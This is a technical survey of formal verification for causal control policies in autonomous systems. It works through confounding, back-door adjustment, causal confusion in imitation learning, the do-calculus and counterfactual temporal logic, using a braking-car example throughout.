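# Formal verification of learned causal control policies in safety-critical autonomous systems

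## Causal models, control policies and what verification proves

A causal control policy is a rule, derived from a model of causes and effects, that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The machine may be a car, an aircraft or a device that doses a drug. Neural networks fitted to recorded data usually make up part of the model, part of the rule, or both. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to establish that the rule meets a stated safety requirement. Any such proof is about a model of the world, and here the model rests on a causal diagram that experts drew or an algorithm inferred from data. The central question of the subject is how much a proof is worth when that diagram may be wrong.

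In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) list driverless cars, space exploration and nuclear decommissioning among the fields that already use autonomous systems, and describe assuring such systems as an unresolved problem. They say the difficulties outside the system itself include modelling an unpredictable physical environment and providing good enough evidence for certification. Certification is approval by an authority or an assessor, and a mathematical proof may be part of the evidence for it.

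### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of one equation per variable and a probability distribution over unobserved random factors. Each equation, also called a mechanism, gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and these random factors. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) writes a mechanism as v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the direct causes (the "parents") and u for the random factors. The arrow replaces an equals sign because changing the causes changes v, but forcing v to a new value does not change its causes.

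The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden common cause. It shows which variables enter each equation but omits the formulas, so many SCMs have the same graph. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while a drawn one allows for an influence that may be zero.

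In a hypothetical example, a car repeatedly approaches places where traffic may have backed up, and each time it either coasts or brakes early. Human drivers can see whether there is a queue ahead, but the logs of their driving contain only the action and the outcome, not whether there was a queue.

| | Queue ahead (20% of encounters) | No queue (80% of encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers brake early | 90% | 10% |
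| Collision if the car coasts | 10% | 0.1% |
| Collision if the car brakes early | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Let Q stand for the queue, A for the action and C for a collision. The true graph has the arrows Q → A, because drivers react to the queue, Q → C, because a vehicle can hit the queue, and A → C. The queue is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and the outcome in the data. Someone who suspects that it exists can represent it with a two-headed arrow between A and C, alongside the arrow A → C. Otherwise they will draw only A → C, and a table of actions and collisions cannot show that this graph is wrong.

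### Seeing and doing

Suppose the logs hold 100,000 encounters. In 20,000 of them there is a queue, which the drivers see. They coast in only 2,000 of these encounters, and 200 of those cases end in a collision. In the 80,000 encounters without a queue, they coast 72,000 times, with 72 collisions. In total, the drivers coast 74,000 times and collide in 272 of those cases, a rate of 0.37%.

If a controller that always coasts replaced the drivers, it would coast toward all 20,000 queues and collide 2,000 times. It would collide another 80 times on clear road. The total is 2,080 collisions in 100,000 encounters, or 2.08%, which is between five and six times the rate in the logs.

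Both figures are correct. The first is a conditional probability, P(C | A = coast), the share of collisions among the cases in which someone was seen to coast. The second is the probability of a collision under an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, whatever would normally have caused it. The notation is do(A = coast). In the SCM, an intervention deletes the equation for A, puts the constant "coast" in its place and leaves every other equation alone; in the graph, it erases the arrows that point into A. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the queue:

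P(C | A = coast) = 0.10 × P(queue | coast) + 0.001 × P(no queue | coast) = 0.37%

P(C | do(A = coast)) = 0.10 × P(queue) + 0.001 × P(no queue) = 2.08%

Drivers coast mostly when the road is clear, so a queue was present in only 2.7% of the logged cases of coasting. The controller coasts whether or not there is a queue, so a queue is present in 20% of the cases where it coasts, which is the overall rate.

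Ranking the two actions by their logged collision rates also puts them in the wrong order. Drivers who braked early collided in 98 of 26,000 cases, or 0.38%, so coasting, at 0.37%, looks slightly safer. But a controller that always brakes early would collide in 0.18% of encounters. More logs of the same kind would not help, since a larger sample would only estimate the 0.37% more precisely. If the logs had recorded the queue, an analyst could have calculated the 2.08% from them. Identification means showing that the available data are enough to compute the effect of an intervention, provided the causal graph is correct.

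Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical case with the same structure. Physicians in a clinic give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else, and the records do not include age. None of the oldest patients recovers under either treatment, so the first treatment has a recovery rate of zero in the records. If every patient received it, however, it would cure 40%, more than the other treatment would.

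Real driving data have gaps of the same kind. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses drone recordings of highway traffic. These include the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers use. In a toy version with yes-or-no variables, the drivers respond perfectly to the light and get an average reward of 1. A controller that exactly reproduces their behaviour, as measured by the recorded variables, gets 0.5. Without the light, the drivers' choices look like coin tosses, so the controller learns to choose at random.

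Counterfactual questions are a third kind, in addition to questions about seeing and doing. They concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different but the random factors had been the same. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is a question about an intervention, while "Did braking hard prevent the accident?" is counterfactual. Answering the second question requires inferring the random factors in that case from what actually happened.

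### Policies and Markov decision processes

A policy is a function from observations to actions. "Always coast" is one of the simplest policies, and a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles is a more complex one. Engineers obtain policies in several ways, including copying human experts and trial and error in a simulator.

Causal inference and verification both often use a Markov decision process (MDP) to reason about what a policy leads to over time. An MDP is a model with states, actions and transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi on a grid. A state consists of the taxi's position, its battery level and whether the passenger is aboard. Each attempt to move succeeds with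 probability 0.9 and leaves the taxi stuck in traffic with probability 0.1. A typical safety question is how likely the battery is to run flat. The model has 93 states on a three-by-three grid and about ten million on a hundred-by-hundred grid. Fixing the policy leaves no choices open, so every sequence of states has a definite probability that a computer can work with.

The braking car can be modeled as an MDP with three states: approaching, safely past, and collided. The model needs a probability of moving from "approaching" to "collided" when the car coasts. An engineer who counts transitions in the logs will get 0.0037, but the controller will face 0.0208. The definition of an MDP allows this mistake because it does not specify whether the probabilities describe what people were seen to do or what happens when a controller acts. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that for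 any MDP whose graph allows hidden common causes of action and outcome, there is a second SCM with the same graph that produces identical logs but responds differently to interventions, so no amount of logged data alone is enough to distinguish the two.

### Proof and testing

A specification is a safety requirement written in a formal language, often a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets its specification. In model checking, the classical method, a program explores every possible execution of a finite model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, contrast this with falsification, a directed search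 for a violation. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.

A proof covers every input in a mathematically defined set, including inputs that nobody chose to test. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They paired each image taken in clear conditions with one from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended each pair, using a weight from 0 (clear) to 1 (full disturbance), and computed how far the steering could drift over all weights at once. On one of their two roads, the calculation spanned 133 camera positions and took minutes. Testing every combination of ten weights at each position would have taken 10^133 runs. One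 policy passed a check at the recorded conditions alone, even though its worst case lay at an intermediate weight.

Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on interstate highways with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of road testing to show with statistical significance that an automated car does better. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that has driven a million miles without a safety driver intervening. The inference that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles could stop holding if other motorists got used to automated cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

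Still, a test on a real road can expose a car to conditions the modeller forgot, which no proof can do. An always-coasting car on a real road would collide about once in 48 encounters, whether or not the model included queues. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) accordingly treats testing as crucial even though it gives no formal guarantee. The report also distinguishes worst-case guarantees, which cover every possibility the model admits, from probabilistic ones, which bound the chance of harm. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain, partly because the systems are large and partly because the guarantees need assumptions about the environment.

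### The conditional form of a result

Every verification result for a causal control policy has the same form:

The policy is safe if the causal graph is right, the mechanisms are accurate within a stated bound, and the specification captures what people mean by safe.

The verifier proves that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it does not check the assumptions. Suppose the requirement for the braking car is that at most 1% of encounters end in collision, and the engineers work from the graph that has only the arrow A → C. On that graph, the collision rate observed when the car coasts equals the rate if the car is made to coast, so they enter the observed 0.37% as the collision probability for coasting. A sound verifier will then prove that "always coast" meets the requirement, even though a car following that policy collides at twice the permitted rate.

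The first two conditions fail in different ways. A mechanism error is an equation that has the right inputs but is numerically inaccurate, and engineers can guard against it with a margin. With 272 collisions in 74,000 cases, a standard confidence interval for the logged rate runs from about 0.32% to 0.41%, and a proof that holds across that whole range allows for sampling error. It does not allow for a graph error, which is a missing, extra or reversed arrow, or an omitted hidden confounder. The true figure of 2.08% lies far outside the range, and more data would only narrow the range and make the engineers more confident of the wrong number.

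The third condition can fail even when the model is perfect. A controller that brakes early at every encounter collides in only 0.18% of them and passes easily. But it brakes unnecessarily in four out of five encounters, which may endanger the drivers behind it.

Dalrymple and colleagues define "guaranteed safe" AI in conditional terms, requiring a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They also require the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification. For the braking car, this means including the queue, but the requirement is of little use to engineers who do not know that the queue matters.

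Experience with steering networks supports this conclusion. Ghalan and colleagues believe that the description of the disturbance, rather than the power of the solvers, limits formal methods. They first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well. They dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A proof based on the formula would have applied to fog that the car never encountered, even in simulation.

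### Two literatures

Causal inference and formal verification developed separately. Causal inference comes largely from statistics, economics, medicine and artificial intelligence, and studies what can be concluded from imperfect data. Formal verification comes from computer science and control engineering, and traditionally starts from a supplied model. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), the verification of dynamical systems became prominent over the past two decades, but its classical techniques often do not suit systems whose dynamics are unknown. In *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025) judge that causal inference and verification with temporal logic are each well established, but that researchers have not sufficiently explored combining them. In most of the earlier work they list, verification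 researchers borrowed ideas about causes to explain why a system had failed a check.

Little work properly combines the two fields, and what exists is recent. Kazemi and colleagues presented the first probabilistic temporal logic with operators for interventions and counterfactuals, and tried it on 4×4 and 6×6 grid worlds. Schmidt and colleagues used causal reasoning to shrink MDPs before checking them, and described their method as a step towards scalability but not yet a complete practical solution.

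*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) is the newest contribution and comes closest to addressing what happens when the causal model is in doubt. It computes bounds on counterfactual probabilities that allow for transition probabilities known only to lie within intervals, and for the many SCMs that fit the same MDP. However, all of those SCMs share one graph, in which the action depends only on the recorded state, so they cannot represent a driver who brakes for a queue that is missing from the logs.

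## How a controller is derived from a causal model

Engineers derive a causal control policy from recorded data and a causal graph. The graph determines which quantities to estimate from the data and how to combine them, so an error in the graph enters the policy before any verifier runs. Engineers may estimate the effects of actions and plan with those estimates, use the graph to choose the inputs of a neural network, imitate an expert, or train a policy in a simulator built on the graph.

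### Adjusting for confounders, then planning

In the braking example, the logs make coasting look marginally safer than braking early. Suppose now that they also record whether there was a queue. An analyst can compare the two actions separately with and without a queue, and weight the results by how common queues are. This is back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the action, y is the outcome, and z runs over the values of the adjustment variables Z. For the car, the formula gives 2.08% for coasting, as before, and 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.18% for braking early.

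| | Collision rate in the logs | Collision rate if a controller always does this |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.37% | 2.08% |
| Brake early | 0.38% | 0.18% |

A learner that picks the action with the lower collision rate in the logs will coast. If it adjusts those rates for confounding, it will brake early and collide less than a tenth as often.

The graph determines which variables belong in Z. A back-door path runs between action and outcome and starts with an arrow into the action, as A ← Q → C does. Such a path can make the two correlate even if the action has no effect. Z must block every back-door path and must not contain any effects of the action. In a chain a → b → c or a fork a ← b → c, putting b into Z blocks the path. In a collider a → b ← c, the path is blocked unless Z contains b or one of its effects. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it "d-separates" them. *Causality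 and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of procrastination and test anxiety, which both affect exam grades. The two may be unrelated among students in general, yet become correlated if an analyst looks only at students with low grades. Adjusting for every recorded variable is therefore unsafe, and the engineers need the graph to decide which ones to leave out.

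The data must also include every action in every situation. Drivers coasted toward 2,000 of the 20,000 queues, which is enough to estimate the 10% collision rate. If they had always braked for queues, the formula would contain a term that nobody could estimate, even with the right graph.

When there is only one decision to make, the planner chooses the action with the lower collision rate. A car that can detect queues can do better by braking early only when there is one. Both actions are equally safe on a clear road, so the car would still collide in 0.18% of encounters, but it would never brake unnecessarily. This policy requires a queue sensor in the car as well as the logged queue data needed for adjustment.

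Bareinboim and colleagues give a sequential back-door condition for a series of decisions. The actions and observations up to each decision must block all back-door paths from that decision to the outcome, in a graph where later actions follow the new policy. If the condition holds, dynamic programming can evaluate the policy from the logs. It starts with the last decision and estimates the expected outcome of each action after each possible history. It then moves back one decision at a time, averaging over what the policy would do next. Some hidden confounding is tolerable. In one of their examples, hidden factors link each of two actions to the observation just before it, but the policy's effect can still be computed. However, engineers can only establish the condition by inspecting the graph.

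### Masking the inputs of a neural policy

A causal mask is a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the inputs of a neural network, so that the network receives only the inputs with an arrow into the action in the causal model. Masks are used to counter causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* as a problem for policies trained to copy an expert. In their example, a network learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on, and it drives badly on the road. An identical network trained without the dashboard in its images has to rely on the view of a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

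De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an additional input. All the networks predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations with almost no error. When the networks were put in control, the ones with the additional input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

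They found the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues published on driving in a realistic video game. Networks that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than networks that did not. But the networks with past positions averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the others, and covered little more than half the distance.

With n inputs there are 2^n possible masks. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network on all of them, drawing a random mask for each training example and giving the network both the mask and the masked inputs. They then searched for the right mask by intervention. In one version they let the network act under different masks and compared the rewards. In the other they asked the expert what to do in states where the network's actions differed most between masks. In the hill and hopping tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to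 find the mask that kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. The method works best if each input represents one thing. When they scrambled the three inputs of the hill task, performance fell because each input mixed the true causes with the previous action.

Masks help with verification because a network cannot depend on an input it never receives, and anyone can confirm this from the network's architecture. However, the same information may still reach the network through other inputs, and if the causal graph is wrong, the mask will be too.

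Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that these failures are causal. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner has access to every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network, plain copying would recover the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to feedback. When a policy relies on its own previous action, a mistake becomes an input at the next step, and the policy drifts into states that the expert rarely visited. If it errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. They recommend correcting for the drift with a simulator, which requires no causal graph. Both groups agree that low error on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence of how a policy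 will behave in control.

Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes hidden confounding, where variables are missing from the record, from causal confusion, where the variables are recorded but their causal role is unknown. No mask can correct the braking car's decision to coast, because the queue is not among the inputs.

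Later researchers have found causal confusion in other settings, but no general solution. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it in robots that learn their goals from human preferences, even when the number of preferences is large. In driving, the misleading variable is often the car's own motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that networks can achieve competitive driving scores from only this motion and navigation information, and calls such shortcuts an open challenge. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a network with one branch that interprets the scene without data on the car's motion, another that uses these data, and a final stage that combines the two plans. They report much less reliance on the shortcut, but the design alone does not rule it out because the motion data still enter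 at the final stage.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, observe that each instance has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to transfer to another. They study a small network that corrects a fixed robot policy. The network learns from the difference between what a human operator does on taking over and what the policy would have done. They prove that if the network receives the policy's action as an input, its training problem is equivalent to copying the operator from scratch, because it can cancel that action. Without that input, their method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. The equivalence holds for any amount of data, but it does harm because a small network then has to learn a whole skill from a few corrections. This fits Spencer and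 colleagues' diagnosis at least as well as a causal one.

### Imitating an expert under a graphical condition

Engineers who imitate experts do not need to measure outcomes, provided that the experts perform well and the copy performs equally well. Suppose the braking car copies the drivers in the original logs, which omit the queue. It can only copy how often they brake, so it chooses at random, coasting in 74% of encounters and braking early in 26%. It collides in 0.74 × 2.08% + 0.26 × 0.18% = 1.59% of encounters, while the drivers collided in 0.37% (370 of 100,000).

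Bareinboim and colleagues present a test for such cases, the imitation back-door condition. It checks each action in a graph where all later actions already follow the copied policy. Either the policy's inputs must block every back-door path from the action to the outcome, or the action must have no remaining influence on the outcome. If every action meets the condition, a policy that reproduces the expert's action frequencies for those inputs will match the expert's average performance in every SCM with the system's causal graph, even if the expert's objective is unknown. The converse also holds when the policy may use everything recorded before each action. If no choice of inputs meets the condition in that case, any such copy will fall short of the expert's average performance in at least one SCM with the same causal graph.

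The braking car fails the test because braking affects collisions and the path A ← Q → C stays open when the car cannot detect the queue. With a queue sensor, the car passes, and the copied policy matches the drivers' collision rate of 0.37%. That is still about twice the 0.18% that planning achieves, because the copied policy also learns to coast toward one queue in ten.

An action can lose its influence when a later one compensates for it. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random models for each of four graphs. In one graph, the imitator has to choose its first action before it can observe a variable that matters, but using the right inputs for its second action makes the first one harmless. A policy whose inputs were chosen by the condition came within 0.04% of the expert's performance on average, a gap due to sampling noise. Copying the expert with all available inputs left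 a gap of 0.26%. In another graph, no choice of inputs meets the condition, but the ordinary methods still produced policies and gave no warning.

### Optimising inside a causal world model

A causal world model is a simulator with one learned mechanism per variable, in which a policy can improve by trial and error without endangering anyone. The graph determines the inputs of each mechanism. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, write the probability of the next state as a product with one factor per variable:

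p(s₁, …, sₙ | previous state) = Π_i p(sᵢ | pa(sᵢ))

Each factor of the causal model depends only on pa(sᵢ), the direct causes of its variable sᵢ, so it is easier to learn than a single model of all the variables. In Cai and colleagues' system, a controller clears faults in a simulated communications network and learns the causal graph as it goes. Acting on one alarm can change only the alarms downstream of it, so the changes after each action indicate which way the graph's arrows point. The system then uses the graph to mask actions, ruling out those that would not address a likely root cause. Cai and colleagues assume no hidden confounders.

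Engineers can run such experiments on a simulated network, but they cannot let a real car coast toward queues to find out what happens. If they instead fit a world model to passive logs, they run into the problem described earlier for MDPs. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, planning with an MDP fitted this way produces a policy that picks the wrong one of two actions in every state. Similarly, a world model of the braking car with only the arrow A → C would reproduce the logged collision rates, but an optimiser using it would choose coasting, and further simulated driving would only confirm that choice.

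*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if the probabilities in a causal model are off by at most a small ε, engineers can use the model to find a policy whose shortfall from the best possible one grows only in proportion to ε. The result covers mechanism errors but not the missing queue, because it requires a model that includes all common causes.

### Agents that adapt must have learned a causal model

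Many capable policies are trained without an explicit causal graph, but Richens and Everitt's main theorem is that an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it. A mixture picks one of several such interventions at random, with given probabilities. The theorem states that for almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as tasks in which a variable affects the spread of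 the utility but not its average.

The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces an agent's utility by 1 and getting wet reduces it by 4, so the agent should carry the umbrella once the chance of rain exceeds 25%. An experimenter forces rain with probability w and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at w = 1/6, it must be treating the natural chance of rain as 10%, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.10 = 0.25. Interventions on air pressure would show in the same way whether pressure influences rain.

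Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected utility is within δ of the best possible. The reconstructed model is then approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may lack arrows for weak influences.

The theorem does not give engineers a graph to check. To extract one, they would need the agent's decisions under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the agent cannot observe. For a car, they would have to stage these situations on real roads or simulate them faithfully, and a faithful simulator already requires the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent adapts well, which is much of what verification is supposed to establish. An agent trained on confounded logs may not adapt well, and Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its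 training data do not identify. The agent has "learned" the model only in the weak sense that its policy contains the same information, and the network need not contain a readable diagram. The proofs also cover only tasks in which the decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment. This excludes most control problems, including the braking car, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

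### Machine-checking the derivation

If engineers do write down a graph, a computer can check the steps from the graph to a formula such as back-door adjustment. The steps use the do-calculus, three rules that Judea Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in an edited copy of the graph:

- Rule 1 drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), after erasing the arrows into X.
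- Rule 2 turns an intervention into an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), after erasing the arrows into X and out of Z.
- Rule 3 drops an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), after erasing the arrows into X and into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W.

For the braking car with the queue on record, the derivation takes three steps:

P(C | do(A)) = Σ_q P(C | do(A), q) P(q | do(A)), by ordinary probability theory

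= Σ_q P(C | A, q) P(q | do(A)), by Rule 2

= Σ_q P(C | A, q) P(q), by Rule 3

Rule 2 applies because removing the arrow out of A leaves only the path A ← Q → C, which conditioning on Q blocks. Rule 3 applies because removing the arrow into A leaves only the path A → C ← Q, which is blocked because C is a collider, so forcing the action gives no information about the queue.

*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that automates the search for such derivations. Its purpose is to grade language models' answers to causal questions, which may be correct even if they look different from the reference answer. The program applies every permitted rule to an expression, then every permitted rule to each result, until it reaches the target expression or a depth limit. Each rewriting step is valid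 given the graph, so the program is sound. Without the depth limit it is also complete, meaning it will find a derivation if there is one. With the limit, a failed search does not prove that no derivation exists. On a benchmark called CLadder, DoVerifier accepted 94% of the answers from the small model Mistral-7B, while exact text matching accepted 58%. DoVerifier handles only single expressions of the form P(y | …), so it could check the uses of Rules 2 and 3 above but not the whole sum.

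The rules depend on d-separation, which is a condition on the shape of a graph. Zhang, Luo and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that it is equivalent to a condition on what the graph means, which they define by how values pass through the equations of an SCM, without using probabilities. They based this definition on noninterference, the computer security requirement that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs.

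Both works take the graph as given, and DoVerifier even accepts one produced by a language model. A graph with only A → C has no back-door path, so Rule 2 gives P(C | do(A)) = P(C | A) in one step. This derivation is valid and results in a policy of coasting.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues do regard the graph as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. If a graph implies that gender has no bearing on recovery once treatment and age are accounted for, and a trial finds that it does, the graph is wrong. But this test needs a graph that implies such an independence, and neither braking graph does. One has two variables joined by an arrow, and the other has three variables with an arrow between every pair, so no pattern in the logs could contradict either.

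## Safety requirements about predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

Before a program can check a policy against a safety requirement, someone has to write the requirement as a formula. They start by choosing atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single moment, such as "there is a queue ahead" or "the car has collided". Each state of the model is labelled with the propositions that are true in it, so a run of the system gives a sequence of labels. A temporal logic formula specifies which sequences are acceptable.

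| Logic | Requirement for the braking car | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Whenever there is a queue ahead, the car brakes until it has stopped or the queue has cleared | G(queue → (braking until (stopped or clear))) |
| Signal temporal logic | For the next ten seconds, the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least 5 metres | G[0,10](gap ≥ 5) |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | At most 1% of encounters end in a collision | P≤0.01(F collided) |

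G means "always" and F means "eventually". Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds these two operators, along with "next" and "until", to the "and", "or", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. "Until" requires the second condition to eventually hold, so a car that keeps braking but never stops violates the first formula if the queue never clears. But a car that brakes too late and comes to rest against the last vehicle in the queue satisfies it, so the engineers would also need G(not collided).

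Signal temporal logic (STL) describes continuously varying quantities, such as speed and distance. Its propositions compare a quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators include time intervals. Manganaris and colleagues explain that an STL formula also has a numerical value, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it. For the formula in the table, subtracting 5 metres from the smallest gap during the ten seconds gives the robustness. A smallest gap of 7 metres gives a robustness of 2, and one of 4 metres gives −1. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies robustness to driving, where a positive value means that the vehicle meets the requirement.

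Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into temporal logic. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites such translations for interstates, intersections and shipping. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a system that translates traffic rules with a large language model.

Probabilistic temporal logics add an operator P, which compares the probability of a formula with a threshold. The formula in the table expresses the 1% limit from the earlier example. Neither this formula nor the definition of an MDP distinguishes observed probabilities from the effects of interventions.

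### Questions about other policies and past cases

Each of these formulas applies to a system with a fixed policy. Kazemi and colleagues point out that existing temporal logics therefore cannot express what would happen if the system switched controllers, or what would have happened in a recorded case with a different controller.

The first limitation is fairly mild. To find out what would happen under another policy, engineers can put that policy into the model and run the checker again. A richer logic is useful mainly for comparing policies within one formula. Probabilistic hyperproperties, which are formulas that refer to several policies at once, already allow this. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that these can express everything about interventions alone that their own logic can express.

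Questions about past cases are harder. Suppose a car coasted and collided, and investigators want to know whether braking early would have prevented the collision. The probability of a collision under early braking is 0.18% on average across new encounters, but in this encounter the random factors behind the collision might also have caused one if the car had braked early.

### The operator I@t.P

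PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic) is Kazemi and colleagues' extension of an established probabilistic logic called PCTL*. It replaces the operator P with

I@t.P≥p(φ)

which means: if intervention I had been applied t steps ago, the probability of φ would have been at least p. The intervention usually replaces one policy with another. If t is greater than zero, the formula is counterfactual. If t is zero, it describes the effect of switching policies now, and if I is also empty, it reduces to the ordinary P. A second operator gives the difference in probability between two interventions, and there are versions of both for expected rewards.

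For the braking car, if I stands for "brake early", the formula I@3.P≥0.99(G[0,20] not collided) is true when a change to that policy three steps ago would have given the car at least a 99% probability of avoiding a collision for 20 steps from that point. Whether it holds depends on the recorded path, whereas an ordinary probabilistic formula can be evaluated from the current state alone.

The 20 steps may extend beyond the end of the recording. Up to that point, PCFTL uses random factors inferred from the recording, and afterwards it uses the ordinary transition probabilities. An analysis that stopped at the end of the recording would rate the two policies as equally safe if neither the recorded path nor the alternative path had hit an obstacle by then, even if one of them left the vehicle heading towards an obstacle.

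### From an MDP to a structural causal model

To give the operator a meaning, Kazemi and colleagues translate the MDP into an SCM with two equations for each time step:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)) and A(t) = π(S(t))

The next state S(t+1) depends on the present state, the action and a random factor U(t), while the policy π determines the action. Each time step has its own variables, so the causal graph has no cycles even if the system can return to an earlier state. Calculating a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the random factors from what happened (abduction), replacing the policy (action), and running the equations again with the inferred factors (prediction).

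Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a plane, for which the first equation is S(t+1) = S(t) + A(t) + U(t). The robot must stay out of the region where its first coordinate is at least 1 and its second is at least 2. Its recorded path ends at (1.3, 2.1), inside the region. Since the equation only adds, subtraction recovers each disturbance exactly:

| Step | Recorded position | Recorded action | Inferred disturbance | New action | New position |
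|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.8, 1.75) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.35) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.8, 1.25) |
| End | (1.3, 2.1) | | | | (0.9, 1.4) |

The new policy would have kept the robot safe. It changes two actions, and either change alone would have been enough. With only the first change, the robot would have ended at (1.3, 1.6), and with only the second, at (0.9, 1.9).

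In an MDP with discrete states, the random factor cannot be recovered by subtraction, because many of its values lead to the same next state. Kazemi and colleagues use Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max SCM, which gives every possible next state a score. The score is the logarithm of the state's transition probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a standard skewed distribution. The system moves to the state with the highest score. With Gumbel random numbers, each state is chosen with exactly its transition probability. For abduction, a program draws many sets of random numbers and keeps only those that would have produced the recorded transition.

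Their example is an unreliable light switch. Pressing it changes the light with probability 0.9, and leaving it alone keeps the light as it is with probability 0.9. Suppose the light was on, nobody pressed the switch, and the light went out. The ordinary probability that the light would have gone out if someone had pressed the switch is 0.9, but the Gumbel-max SCM gives 1. The random numbers that turned the light off at odds of nine to one against would also have turned it off at odds of nine to one in favour. This property, counterfactual stability, means that the outcome stays the same unless the intervention makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one.

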